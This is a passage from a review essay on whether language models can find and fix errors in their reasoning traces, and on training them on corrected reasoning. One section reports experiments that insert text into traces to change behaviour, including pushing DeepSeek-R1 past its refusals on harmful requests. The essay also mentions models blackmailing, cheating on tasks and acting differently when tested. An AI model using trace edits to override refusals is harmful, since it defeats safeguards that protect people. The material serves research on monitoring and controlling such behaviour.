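Readable reasoning can also improve results without the model correcting itself. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that for users, being able to see a model's reasoning is itself "a capabilities improvement". Nostalgebraist had been struggling with a task at work that OpenAI's o3-mini could almost do. It kept failing at one apparently easy part, and no change to the prompt helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning, and nostalgebraist quickly saw from it that the model could do this part only if it had room to write enough steps. The token counts that OpenAI reported for o3-mini suggested that it had not been writing enough. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, a setting for reasoning length would have fixed the problem without visible reasoning, but only for someone who had already guessed that length was the problem.

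This is one person's experience with one task, though Arike also lists prompt improvement and debugging among the business benefits of visible reasoning. Anthropic said it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning because users generally trust an answer more when they can see how the model reached it. But it called the feature a research preview and left open whether later models would have it. OpenAI was already showing o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Companies have therefore been willing to give up some of the benefit to users, even while the underlying trace stayed readable.

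The related claim about researchers does not depend on what customers can see. Another commenter under Arike's post suggested that traces help a company's own researchers understand where a model falls short and design training to address it, and considered this one of the stronger arguments against a switch to neuralese. In the running-total example, the answer 61 shows a researcher only that the model failed. The trace also shows that the model remembered all four values but got one addition wrong, so the researcher could add practice in arithmetic rather than recall. The claim would be false if researchers with access to traces found and fixed weaknesses no faster than those with only answers and test scores.

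Both claims could be true even if models are bad at correcting themselves. Unlike premise 3, they also require a trace that people can understand, so they give developers a more direct reason to keep reasoning text that a human monitor can read. That reason may not last, since nostalgebraist accepted that users might eventually have no useful insights to offer about a strongly superhuman model's reasoning.

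## Critiquing and editing reasoning while the model works

Researchers can test the first premise, that a model can find faults in its readable reasoning, without changing the model's weights. They ask the model for an answer, then a criticism of that answer, and then a revision. A rise in accuracy supports the premise, unless the same computation used for fresh attempts would have raised accuracy just as much.

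### The generate, critique and revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a simple version of this loop. One model does all the work under three prompts:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a first answer.
2. **Critique.** It reads the problem and its answer, and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt encourage it to point to a particular phrase or line and propose a particular change.
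3. **Revise.** It reads the problem again, along with all the earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new answer.

The second and third steps repeat up to four times, or until the model finds nothing more to change. In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticized the program as slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the revised program.

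Across seven tasks, the loop improved the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. Many of the largest gains came on tasks such as writing a more engaging reply, where the score was based on which version people or GPT-4 preferred. In school mathematics the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT judged that everything looked good in 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points, so the models could fix some mistakes they had failed to notice.

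*Reflexion* (2023) used outside information from the start. An agent attempts a task and receives a score or a pass/fail result from its environment. It uses this to write a summary of what went wrong, which it reads before its next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. It also improved results by 20% on questions that require several facts and by up to 11% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

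### Without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked how much of the reported progress depended on outside information. They ran the loop two ways. In the first, they checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the second, called *intrinsic self-correction*, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

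| Model and benchmark | First answer | With answer key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Without the answer key, which had prevented revisions from making any right answer wrong, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

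Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains earlier work reported from revision came from comparing it with a weak alternative. One of the tasks in *Self-Refine* was to write a sentence containing a long list of concepts, and the feedback prompt described this requirement more clearly than the first prompt. When Huang's group put the clearer instruction in the first prompt, the score rose to 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%. In another test, copies of a model criticised one another's answers to GSM8K questions. With nine responses per question, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

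### When a critic does more harm than good

A critic that catches most errors can still lower accuracy, because it also flags some correct solutions, and the model may make these wrong when it revises them. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, with ten steps in each solution and one wrong step in each failed solution. A critic flags a wrong step 60% of the time and a sound step 1% of the time. When the model revises the flagged solutions, half of the wrong ones become right and half of the right ones become wrong. Since the critic could wrongly flag any of the ten steps in a correct solution, it flags 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%, of correct solutions.

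The critic flags 12 of the 20 wrong solutions, and the model fixes 6 of them. The critic also flags 8 of the 80 correct solutions, and the model changes 4 of them to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the same critic checks a model that solves 90 of the 100 problems, the model fixes 3 wrong solutions and changes 4.5 correct ones to wrong ones on average, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

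In general, let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *h* the share of wrong solutions that the critic flags, and *f* the share of right solutions that it flags. Let *r* be the chance that revision repairs a flagged wrong solution, and *d* the chance that it damages a flagged right one. Accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × h × r − a × f × d.

Revision helps only when the first product is larger than the second. In the example, the products are equal when the model starts at about 86%. An answer key makes *f* zero, so revision can't make the results worse.

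Long traces make the problem worse. If each solution has 50 steps instead of ten, a critic with the same 1% false-alarm rate flags about 40% of correct solutions. The model that started at 80% would fix 6 solutions, break about 16 and finish at about 70%. A critic of long reasoning must therefore almost never flag a sound step, or the model must be good at recognising false alarms when it revises.

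*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the combined result of flagging and revising. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B kept only 91.7% of its right answers but fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama had far more to gain because 29% of its initial answers were wrong.

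Asking Llama to be more critical didn't make it a better judge. Averaged over three benchmarks, the critical prompt raised the share of wrong answers Llama fixed from 29.3% to 48.7%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the first share and raised the second.

### What has changed since 2023

Newer models are much better at finding errors when asked to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked models to locate the first wrong step in a piece of written reasoning. The comparison was between GPT-4, the older model, and two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and o3.

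| Task in which the error occurs | GPT-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 62.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Matching brackets | 17.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

Training to reason accounts for only part of this. One version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasons before answering and another doesn't. The reasoning version scored 76.4% at finding arithmetic errors and the other 76.0%, but in word sorting they scored 50.8% and 2.8%. These results are far better than those of the judges in Du and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks differ, because a judge can recognise a wrong step without knowing which steps changed the model's chance of success.

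Unaided revision has improved too. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without outside feedback. The clearest gains came on SAT puzzles, in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check by substituting it into the formula. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

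The models made more bad changes where answers were harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. DeepSeek V3.1 did better on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, correcting 15.0% and spoiling 8.5%. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

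So the general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning is out of date, at least for problems with answers that are easy to check. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with extra independent attempts, so part of the gain may come from trying again rather than from finding a fault. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It reports that a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them. Giving the model its own guess about where the error lay reduced the share it corrected to 12.8%, so a bad diagnosis can evidently be worse than none. Several rounds of reflection raised the share to 60.8%, apparently because the model kept solving the problem again.

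Many developers of these systems have responded by supplying a better check. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising answers uses an external signal, such as the result of running the code or a solver's output. They rank these signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that systems using more reliable signals have demonstrated stronger improvement.

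### Training a model to judge its own work

Another approach uses an external signal during training, so that the model needs less help afterwards. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections helped little. The model either learned to correct the mistakes it had made before fine-tuning but not the ones it made afterwards, or stopped making substantial changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because a model could get full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

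Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards a correct second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This teaches the model to make useful changes instead of repeating itself. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

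r<sub>2</sub> + α(r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>).

For example, when α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

After this training, the model got 60.0% of its first answers and 64.4% of its revised answers right, without seeing an answer key. Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, about 2% compared with 30% before training. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, a different Gemini model trained this way gained more from revision, improving from 52.4% to 64.6%.

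Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts, allowing 32 solutions per problem. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent attempts improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Making 16 attempts, revising each once and then taking the most common answer improved it by 10.5 points. This is good evidence that a suitably trained model gains something from reading its earlier work that it would not gain from starting again.

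*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. The model solves a batch of problems, and training rewards correct answers. The model then receives one of its own solutions to each problem, with a general instruction to review and improve it, and training again rewards correct answers. The instruction never indicates whether the solution was right. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME, the school mathematics exam. Each score is the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

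| Training | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 29.2% | 45.3% |
| Outcome reward on first answers only | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% |

Revision raised the released model's score by about 16 points without any special training. Training with an outcome reward on first answers improved the model but cut the gain from revision to about 10 points. ThinkTwice improved first answers more and kept the gain at 16 points, even though fewer wrong answers were left to fix. Late in training, the model almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The extra phase added only 3% to the training time for the same number of steps. Some of the gain from revision may have little to do with finding faults, though, since Jiao and colleagues describe cases where the first solution was unfinished and the second completed it.

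Both methods need problems with answers that a program can check. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, and a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, the *verifier*, to assess the proof itself. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed, and the verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. It could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it, so the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the faults were real. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

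They then trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily see flaws. The new reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment),

where the second term depends on both predicting the score and identifying real faults. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the generator calls it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the generator describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix every flaw it can before it finishes.

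At test time, the trained generator revised its proofs for up to eight attempts, stopping early if it gave its own proof full marks. Proofs improved as the limit on attempts increased, and the ones it rated highest were much better than its average proof. The verifier graded these proofs, so it could have missed the same errors as the generator. For the hardest problems, the researchers used far more computation, starting with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, and human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Of all this evidence, the proof results support premise 1 most strongly, because the model judged whole arguments without reference solutions. But it did so after extensive training in criticism,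 starting from human judgments.

### Self-correction in the reasoning trace

In most of these experiments, a model revised a finished solution or proof. Reasoning models also correct themselves partway through a trace, without a separate request. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied how often models do this and whether it goes with correct answers in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They used GPT-4o to label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 open models, some of which also handled images. For each behaviour, they calculated the *lift*, which is accuracy when the behaviour was present minus accuracy when it was absent.

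Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of responses from comparable models without reasoning training. Its lift was 12.4 points for text-only models and 20.1 points for models that used images. *Confidence calibration*, in which a model's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning, had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points in text-only models, but reasoning training barely made it more common. That lift may be inflated, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was justified.

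Self-correction may still help when the lift is low, because a model has more reason to correct itself on a hard problem or after a mistake, and both make a wrong answer more likely. Nyandwi and colleagues partly allowed for this by sampling eight responses to each question from Qwen3-4B. On the same question, responses with self-correction were more accurate than those without it, by 27 points for the reasoning version and 8 points for the ordinary version. Among text-only and image-using responses in which GPT-4o had found a reasoning failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to be right. The association was much weaker in larger models. In one family that handles images, the lift fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion.

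These are correlations, so they can't establish that the corrections caused the right answers. Von Recum and colleagues came closer to a causal test by deliberately damaging traces. They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, cut each off at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, changed the text and let the same model continue eight times. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another subject. The models usually reached the right answer in most of the eight continuations. Larger models were generally more robust, and early damage did more harm than late damage.

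Recovering from some kinds of damage more than tripled the length of the trace. Recovery also seems to depend on short expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When another model paraphrased the trace while keeping its meaning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell. This gives some support to inserting "Ah, I made a mistake" after an error. But every model had already solved every problem in the test, so recovering from a planted error was probably easier than finding a mistake that came from a gap in the model's knowledge.

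### Inserting text to change what a model does

A robust model may also ignore or undo an edit that someone wants it to follow. Researchers tested this on three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, by inserting short sentences into traces to change the models' behaviour. They compared three methods:

- **Targeted substitution** watches for phrases such as "I should refuse", replaces them with prepared text and lets the model continue from there.
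- **Random insertion** adds the prepared text at random places, on average once for every tenth of the trace.
- **Resampling** goes back to just before an unwanted phrase and has the model write that part again, up to ten times, until the phrase is gone.

In two of the five settings, the researchers tried to stop a model from blackmailing someone or cheating on a task. A third involved a model that behaved differently when it noticed signs of a test. In the other two, they tried to make DeepSeek-R1 comply with harmful requests, once after telling it that refusing would lead to retraining.

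Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution beat it only in the cheating setting, where phrases such as "expected.json" may have been unusually good signs of what the model would do next. Resampling had little effect in any setting because the model tended to express the same intention in other words. Inserting text also improved on the results of a carefully chosen prompt alone. But for ordinary harmful requests, no method worked without such a prompt, because the model refused almost at once and left little reasoning to edit.

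The edits did not always work. When DeepSeek-R1 received a request for advice on insurance fraud, the researchers replaced its first move towards refusal with a statement that it would help. It went back to refusing, and complied only after a second replacement. The researchers also examined 30 failures of targeted substitution on harmful requests. In 83%, the phrase detector had missed the refusal, so the needed edit was never made. In the other 17%, the trace appeared to follow the change but the final answer did not. These percentages describe only failures in one setting, so they do not show how often models ignore edits overall.

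The experiments show that inserting a few words can change what a model does, and the proposed method of repairing traces depends on this. They give less support to the idea that the words must go in a carefully chosen place. Premise 1 requires a model's chosen edits to work better than random ones, but in these experiments random placement usually did better than targeted placement. However, the targeted method only matched phrases from a list, and the goal was to change behaviour rather than repair an error. A reminder to act ethically can work almost anywhere in a trace, whereas correcting 45 to 47 in a running total helps only if the model uses the corrected number in later steps.

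## Training a model on its own corrected reasoning

Correcting a model's reasoning trace while it works improves one answer, but the model may make the same mistake on the next problem. To make the improvement last, a developer can train the model on the corrected trace. Premise 2 is that this training adds something outcome reward alone does not. This is plausible because outcome reward gives a model very little information about where its reasoning went wrong.

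### Eight attempts at one problem

Outcome reward does not solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps mattered. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and only the third is right. Under DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the third attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38.

Suppose the fifth attempt is correct for 51 steps and gets a sign wrong in step 52. Every token in it has the same advantage of −0.38, so training discourages the 51 good steps as much as the error. Over thousands of problems this partly averages out, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts. But the averaging takes many attempts, and more when the traces are long.

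If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing, even if most of its reasoning was sound. This happens often on hard problems. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on olympiad-level mathematics problems chosen for their difficulty. At the start of training, more than 80% of the groups had no successful attempts. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for the first mistake in failed attempts, and more than 60% of the mistakes it found came after the 50th step.

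### Scoring each step

One remedy is a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of an attempt. Ideally the score reflects how much the step changed the chance of success. Du and colleagues measured this change by sampling 50 continuations from every paragraph break, which for a trace of 100 steps takes about 5,000 continuations. That is too much compute to spend throughout training, so developers usually collect step-by-step data once and train the process reward model to predict the scores.

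In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues trace this approach to Lightman and colleagues, who paid people to label individual steps and found that rewarding steps worked better than rewarding outcomes. Much of the later work tries to avoid the cost of those labels, but it still requires substantial resources. According to Yang and colleagues, one series of process reward models for mathematics required about three million rollouts and complicated filtering. A model in training can also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

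*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score, even from a perfect scorer, marks a step as bad without supplying a better one. If a model writes that −24 + 71 is 45, a process reward model can penalize the 45, but the model must find 47 by itself, whereas an edit supplies it.

Nobody has yet shown that edits train models better than process rewards do. Yang's group left process reward models out of its experiments because no good ones existed for the models it used, and Yakovleva's group compared its method only with other kinds of training.

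### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

*STaR* (2022) is an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the developer keeps the reasoning that led to right answers. For each problem the model got wrong, the developer gives it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both sets and repeats the process.

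The second set is a crude form of correction, because the model starts again with the answer in view, without identifying where its first attempt went wrong. The method still improved performance on new symbolic and verbal problems. But it needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. It also works poorly on yes-or-no questions, where a model can guess the right answer half the time and poor reasoning gets through the filter.

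### Intervention Training

Yang and colleagues' method, Intervention Training (InT), is much closer to the procedure that the commenter under Arike's post proposed. It works like this:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model receives its failed attempt and a reference solution, usually one that a person wrote. It checks the attempt step by step and identifies the first error.
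3. It writes a single replacement step. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
4. They cut off the attempt just before the error, add the replacement and let the model continue 32 times. It no longer has the reference solution.
5. If at least one continuation succeeds, they fine-tune the model on the sound beginning of the attempt and the replacement step.
6. They then apply ordinary outcome-reward reinforcement learning.

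The method targets the first error because later errors often result from it. It relies on the model being better at comparing its work with a correct solution than at producing one.

Before any training, the researchers tested the replacement steps on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The table shows the model's results on 32 more attempts from different starting points.

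| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| The old attempt, up to the error | 31 | 0.0726% |
| The old attempt, including the error | 29 | 0.0713% |
| A replacement step written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| A replacement step written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

The researchers describe the rise from 0.0713% to 1.56% as a 22-fold increase, but the lower success rates don't fit the counts of solved problems. With 32 attempts at each of 334 problems, each row covers 10,688 attempts. Solving 29 different problems takes at least 29 successes, which is 0.27% of the attempts, not 0.0713%. Unless the researchers counted attempts differently in the two columns, the increase was less than sixfold. The counts of solved problems are safer to rely on, and they still show a large effect.

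Restarting just before the error worked no better than starting the problem over. Knowing where the mistake was therefore helped little unless the model also had something better to write there.

The reference solution mattered even more. Replacement steps written with it let the model solve 40 more problems than fresh attempts did, compared with 7 more for steps written without it. The gain of 7 is small enough to be chance, and the model had used extra computation to review its work. On these problems, the model could make good use of a correction but could rarely produce one unaided. Madaan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with revision.

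This is a hard test of self-critique, because a model that has failed a problem 128 times may lack the idea it needs. It might diagnose its mistakes better on problems it sometimes solves. A larger model also wrote better corrections. When Qwen3-30B wrote the replacement steps using the reference solution, the small model solved 101 of the problems.

The replacement step can also carry an idea from the reference solution, even if it leaves out the final answer. To test whether it does more than that, the researchers compared it with a *hint*, a passage from the first third of the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 11 with hints, 18 with replacement steps and 25 with both. This suggests that help at the point of the error is more useful than help at the start, but the comparison is biased toward replacement steps because the researchers had picked problems that the model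 failed to solve in 16 attempts with hints.

### What InT adds to ordinary training

The commenter hadn't specified which part of the repaired trace to train on. Yang and colleagues tried several options on 235 problems. A model fine-tuned on the beginning of the attempt and the replacement step solved 202 of them. Leaving out the beginning reduced this to 162, probably because the model then began its attempts differently and made other mistakes that the correction didn't address. Adding the successful continuation reduced it to 111. The researchers think that copying a whole solution narrows what a model will try.

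The best version of the training text leaves out the original mistake. InT therefore teaches a model to write a good step where it used to write a bad one, but does not directly teach it to notice a mistake and go back.

For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on corrections to 1,076 problems, then trained it for 400 steps with reinforcement learning. They compared this with several other ways of preparing the model. The last column here averages only the four test benchmarks, while the published average also includes the score on the training problems. The first two benchmarks measure accuracy on a single attempt, and the other two measure the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

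| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions first | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
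| Fine-tuning on complete rewritten solutions first | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| InT first | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

InT's headline result is a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which put the small model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But reinforcement learning alone produced 11.8 of those points, and InT added the other 2.2, on a test of only 40 problems. Across the four benchmarks, InT added about 3 points.

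Information from the reference solutions cannot by itself explain this gain. Fine-tuning directly on the solutions made the model worse than it was before any training. Asking the model to rewrite its whole attempt while seeing the reference solution also worked less well than reinforcement learning alone. InT used the same kind of information and was the only one of these methods that clearly helped.

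The reference solution made most of the repairs possible, and the model likely benefited from them because they were short. A replacement step was typically under 200 tokens, in attempts that averaged nearly 7,000, so almost all of the training text was already natural for the model. Human solutions look very different from what the model would write, and imitating them disrupted what it could already do.

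InT also used more computation than plain reinforcement learning. The researchers tested corrections on about 4,000 problems with 32 continuations each, or roughly 130,000 additional attempts. They did not check how well plain reinforcement learning would do with the same extra computation.

### Training on the corrected words alone

InT's fine-tuning includes everything the model wrote before the error, whereas Yakovleva and colleagues apply their main training signal only to the words an editor changed. They wanted a model to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as writing only in capitals, using no commas or reasoning in a particular language.

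In their example, the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. When the model starts reasoning in English, an editor replaces the first English word with a Chinese one, and the model continues from there. If it slips back into English, the editor corrects it again. Once the model is reasoning steadily in Chinese, it may write the answer in Chinese too, so the editor switches the answer back to English. The process allows up to ten edits, and the corrected spans average fewer than two tokens.

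If s is the text before a correction and y is the corrected text, the loss for that correction is

−log π(y | s),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to y. A corrected token with a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0, and training pushes the loss down by making the token more likely. At 90% the loss is only about 0.1. A second term discourages the model from changing how it writes the uncorrected text that follows.

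The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one on a fixed set of corrections and the other on corrections collected continually as the model improved. The three baselines were fine-tuning on the same corrected traces in full, fine-tuning on complete GPT-5 responses, and GRPO with compliance as the reward.

| Training | Follows the trained instructions | Follows new kinds of instruction | IMO-AnswerBench |
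|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Full corrected traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Full GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits, fixed set | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits, new ones throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Training on fresh edits raised compliance from 13% to 97%, compared with 64% for GRPO. Mathematics scores fell by about 2 points, or 4 with the fixed set, while imitating GPT-5 lowered them by 18. The model trained on fresh edits became very good at following the six kinds of instruction in its training, but it followed unfamiliar ones only half as often as the model trained on the fixed set.

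Before training, Qwen3-32B never followed the instruction to reason in JSON, a structured data format. After GRPO it still never did, presumably because every attempt in each group failed, so it had no successes to learn from. With fresh edits, it complied 95% of the time.

The comparison with GRPO does not isolate the benefit of editing, because GRPO used only a pass or fail for each attempt, whereas the edits came from GPT-5 and from scripts that knew the rule and how to satisfy it. A better comparison is between the fixed set of edits and the full corrected traces, since both used the same text. Training on the whole text gave 40% compliance, and concentrating on the corrected words gave 87%. The extra term that discourages other changes explains little of the difference, because compliance was still 85% without it. This is the clearest evidence that marking which words to change helps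 beyond the information in the correction.

However, this is evidence about how well the model follows instructions, and removing a comma is much easier than repairing a proof. The training didn't make the model better at mathematics. It also made the reasoning trace more controllable, which may be unwelcome to anyone monitoring the trace.

In a second experiment, the researchers used edits to teach the model to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it. On prompts with one requirement of a kind seen in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. On unseen kinds, it fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Diagnosis was again the weak point. Even after training on corrected reviews, the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a requirement. Of those revisions, 62% succeeded, so the model repaired only about one bad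 draft in nine.

### Using feedback to judge every word

A model can also learn from a diagnosis without writing a correction. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model attempt a problem and collect feedback, such as an error message from running its code. They then put the feedback in the prompt and have the same model work out how likely it would have been to write each token of its original attempt. The model with the feedback serves as a teacher, and the model without it learns to match the teacher's predictions. Each possible next token gets its own advantage:

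A = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

In one example, a user asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model's code included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, most tokens were about as likely as before, so their advantages were close to zero, but the part of the code that set the end of the range became much less likely. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 10%, its advantage is about −2.2. The model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails, as long as the feedback contains more than whether the attempt passed or failed.

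The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. To test what caused the improvement, they averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same one. The method still beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even without better credit assignment. Giving each possible token its own advantage improved the results further.

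After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages and test results as feedback, 42.6% with only examples of the model's own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both. Identifying the successful solutions required only a pass-or-fail check, so much of the useful information came from the model's own work. However, the method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It helped the smallest Qwen3 models little, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with it than with GRPO.

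The programming score is also weak evidence of performance on new problems, because the model practised on the same 131 problems that made up the test, although the final score used a fuller set of checks. On separate test questions in science and tool use, where the feedback consisted only of successful attempts, Hübotter and colleagues report an average of 70.2% for their method and 66.6% for GRPO. But in a later comparison by another group, on unseen problems in programming, mathematics and science, their method scored about 3 points lower than GRPO with both models tested.

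### Learning from earlier attempts

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, which proposes a related method called LEAF. They noticed that a model making independent attempts often repeats the same wrong answer. LEAF gives the model a memory of its last attempt, the verdict and any other feedback, and asks it to check the problem again. The memory resets after every five attempts so that the model doesn't keep refining a bad approach.

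Training begins after 20 attempts at each training problem. The teacher is the model given a memory that previously led to a right answer. The student is the same model given only the problem, and it learns to match the teacher's predictions on text the student has written. The student has no memory at test time.

On unseen problems, LEAF scored 64.7% with Qwen3-8B and 63.0% with Olmo-3-7B. These scores were 1.59 and 1.83 points above the best competing method, and 5.3 and 3.1 points above the models before this training. The whole process took about 30% less computation than GRPO. LEAF therefore comes closest to the fair test of premise 2, in which repaired reasoning has to beat outcome reward without a larger budget, and it passed by a small margin.

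Two further results suggest that the improvement did not come simply from having more correct answers to copy. Models fine-tuned on LEAF's successful answers, rewritten as self-contained solutions, scored about 58%, lower than before training. In another test, replacing the feedback in the teacher's memory with feedback from a different attempt reduced the Qwen teacher's accuracy on programming problems from 83.0% to 69.3%, so the teacher was using the details of the feedback and not just responding to a longer prompt.

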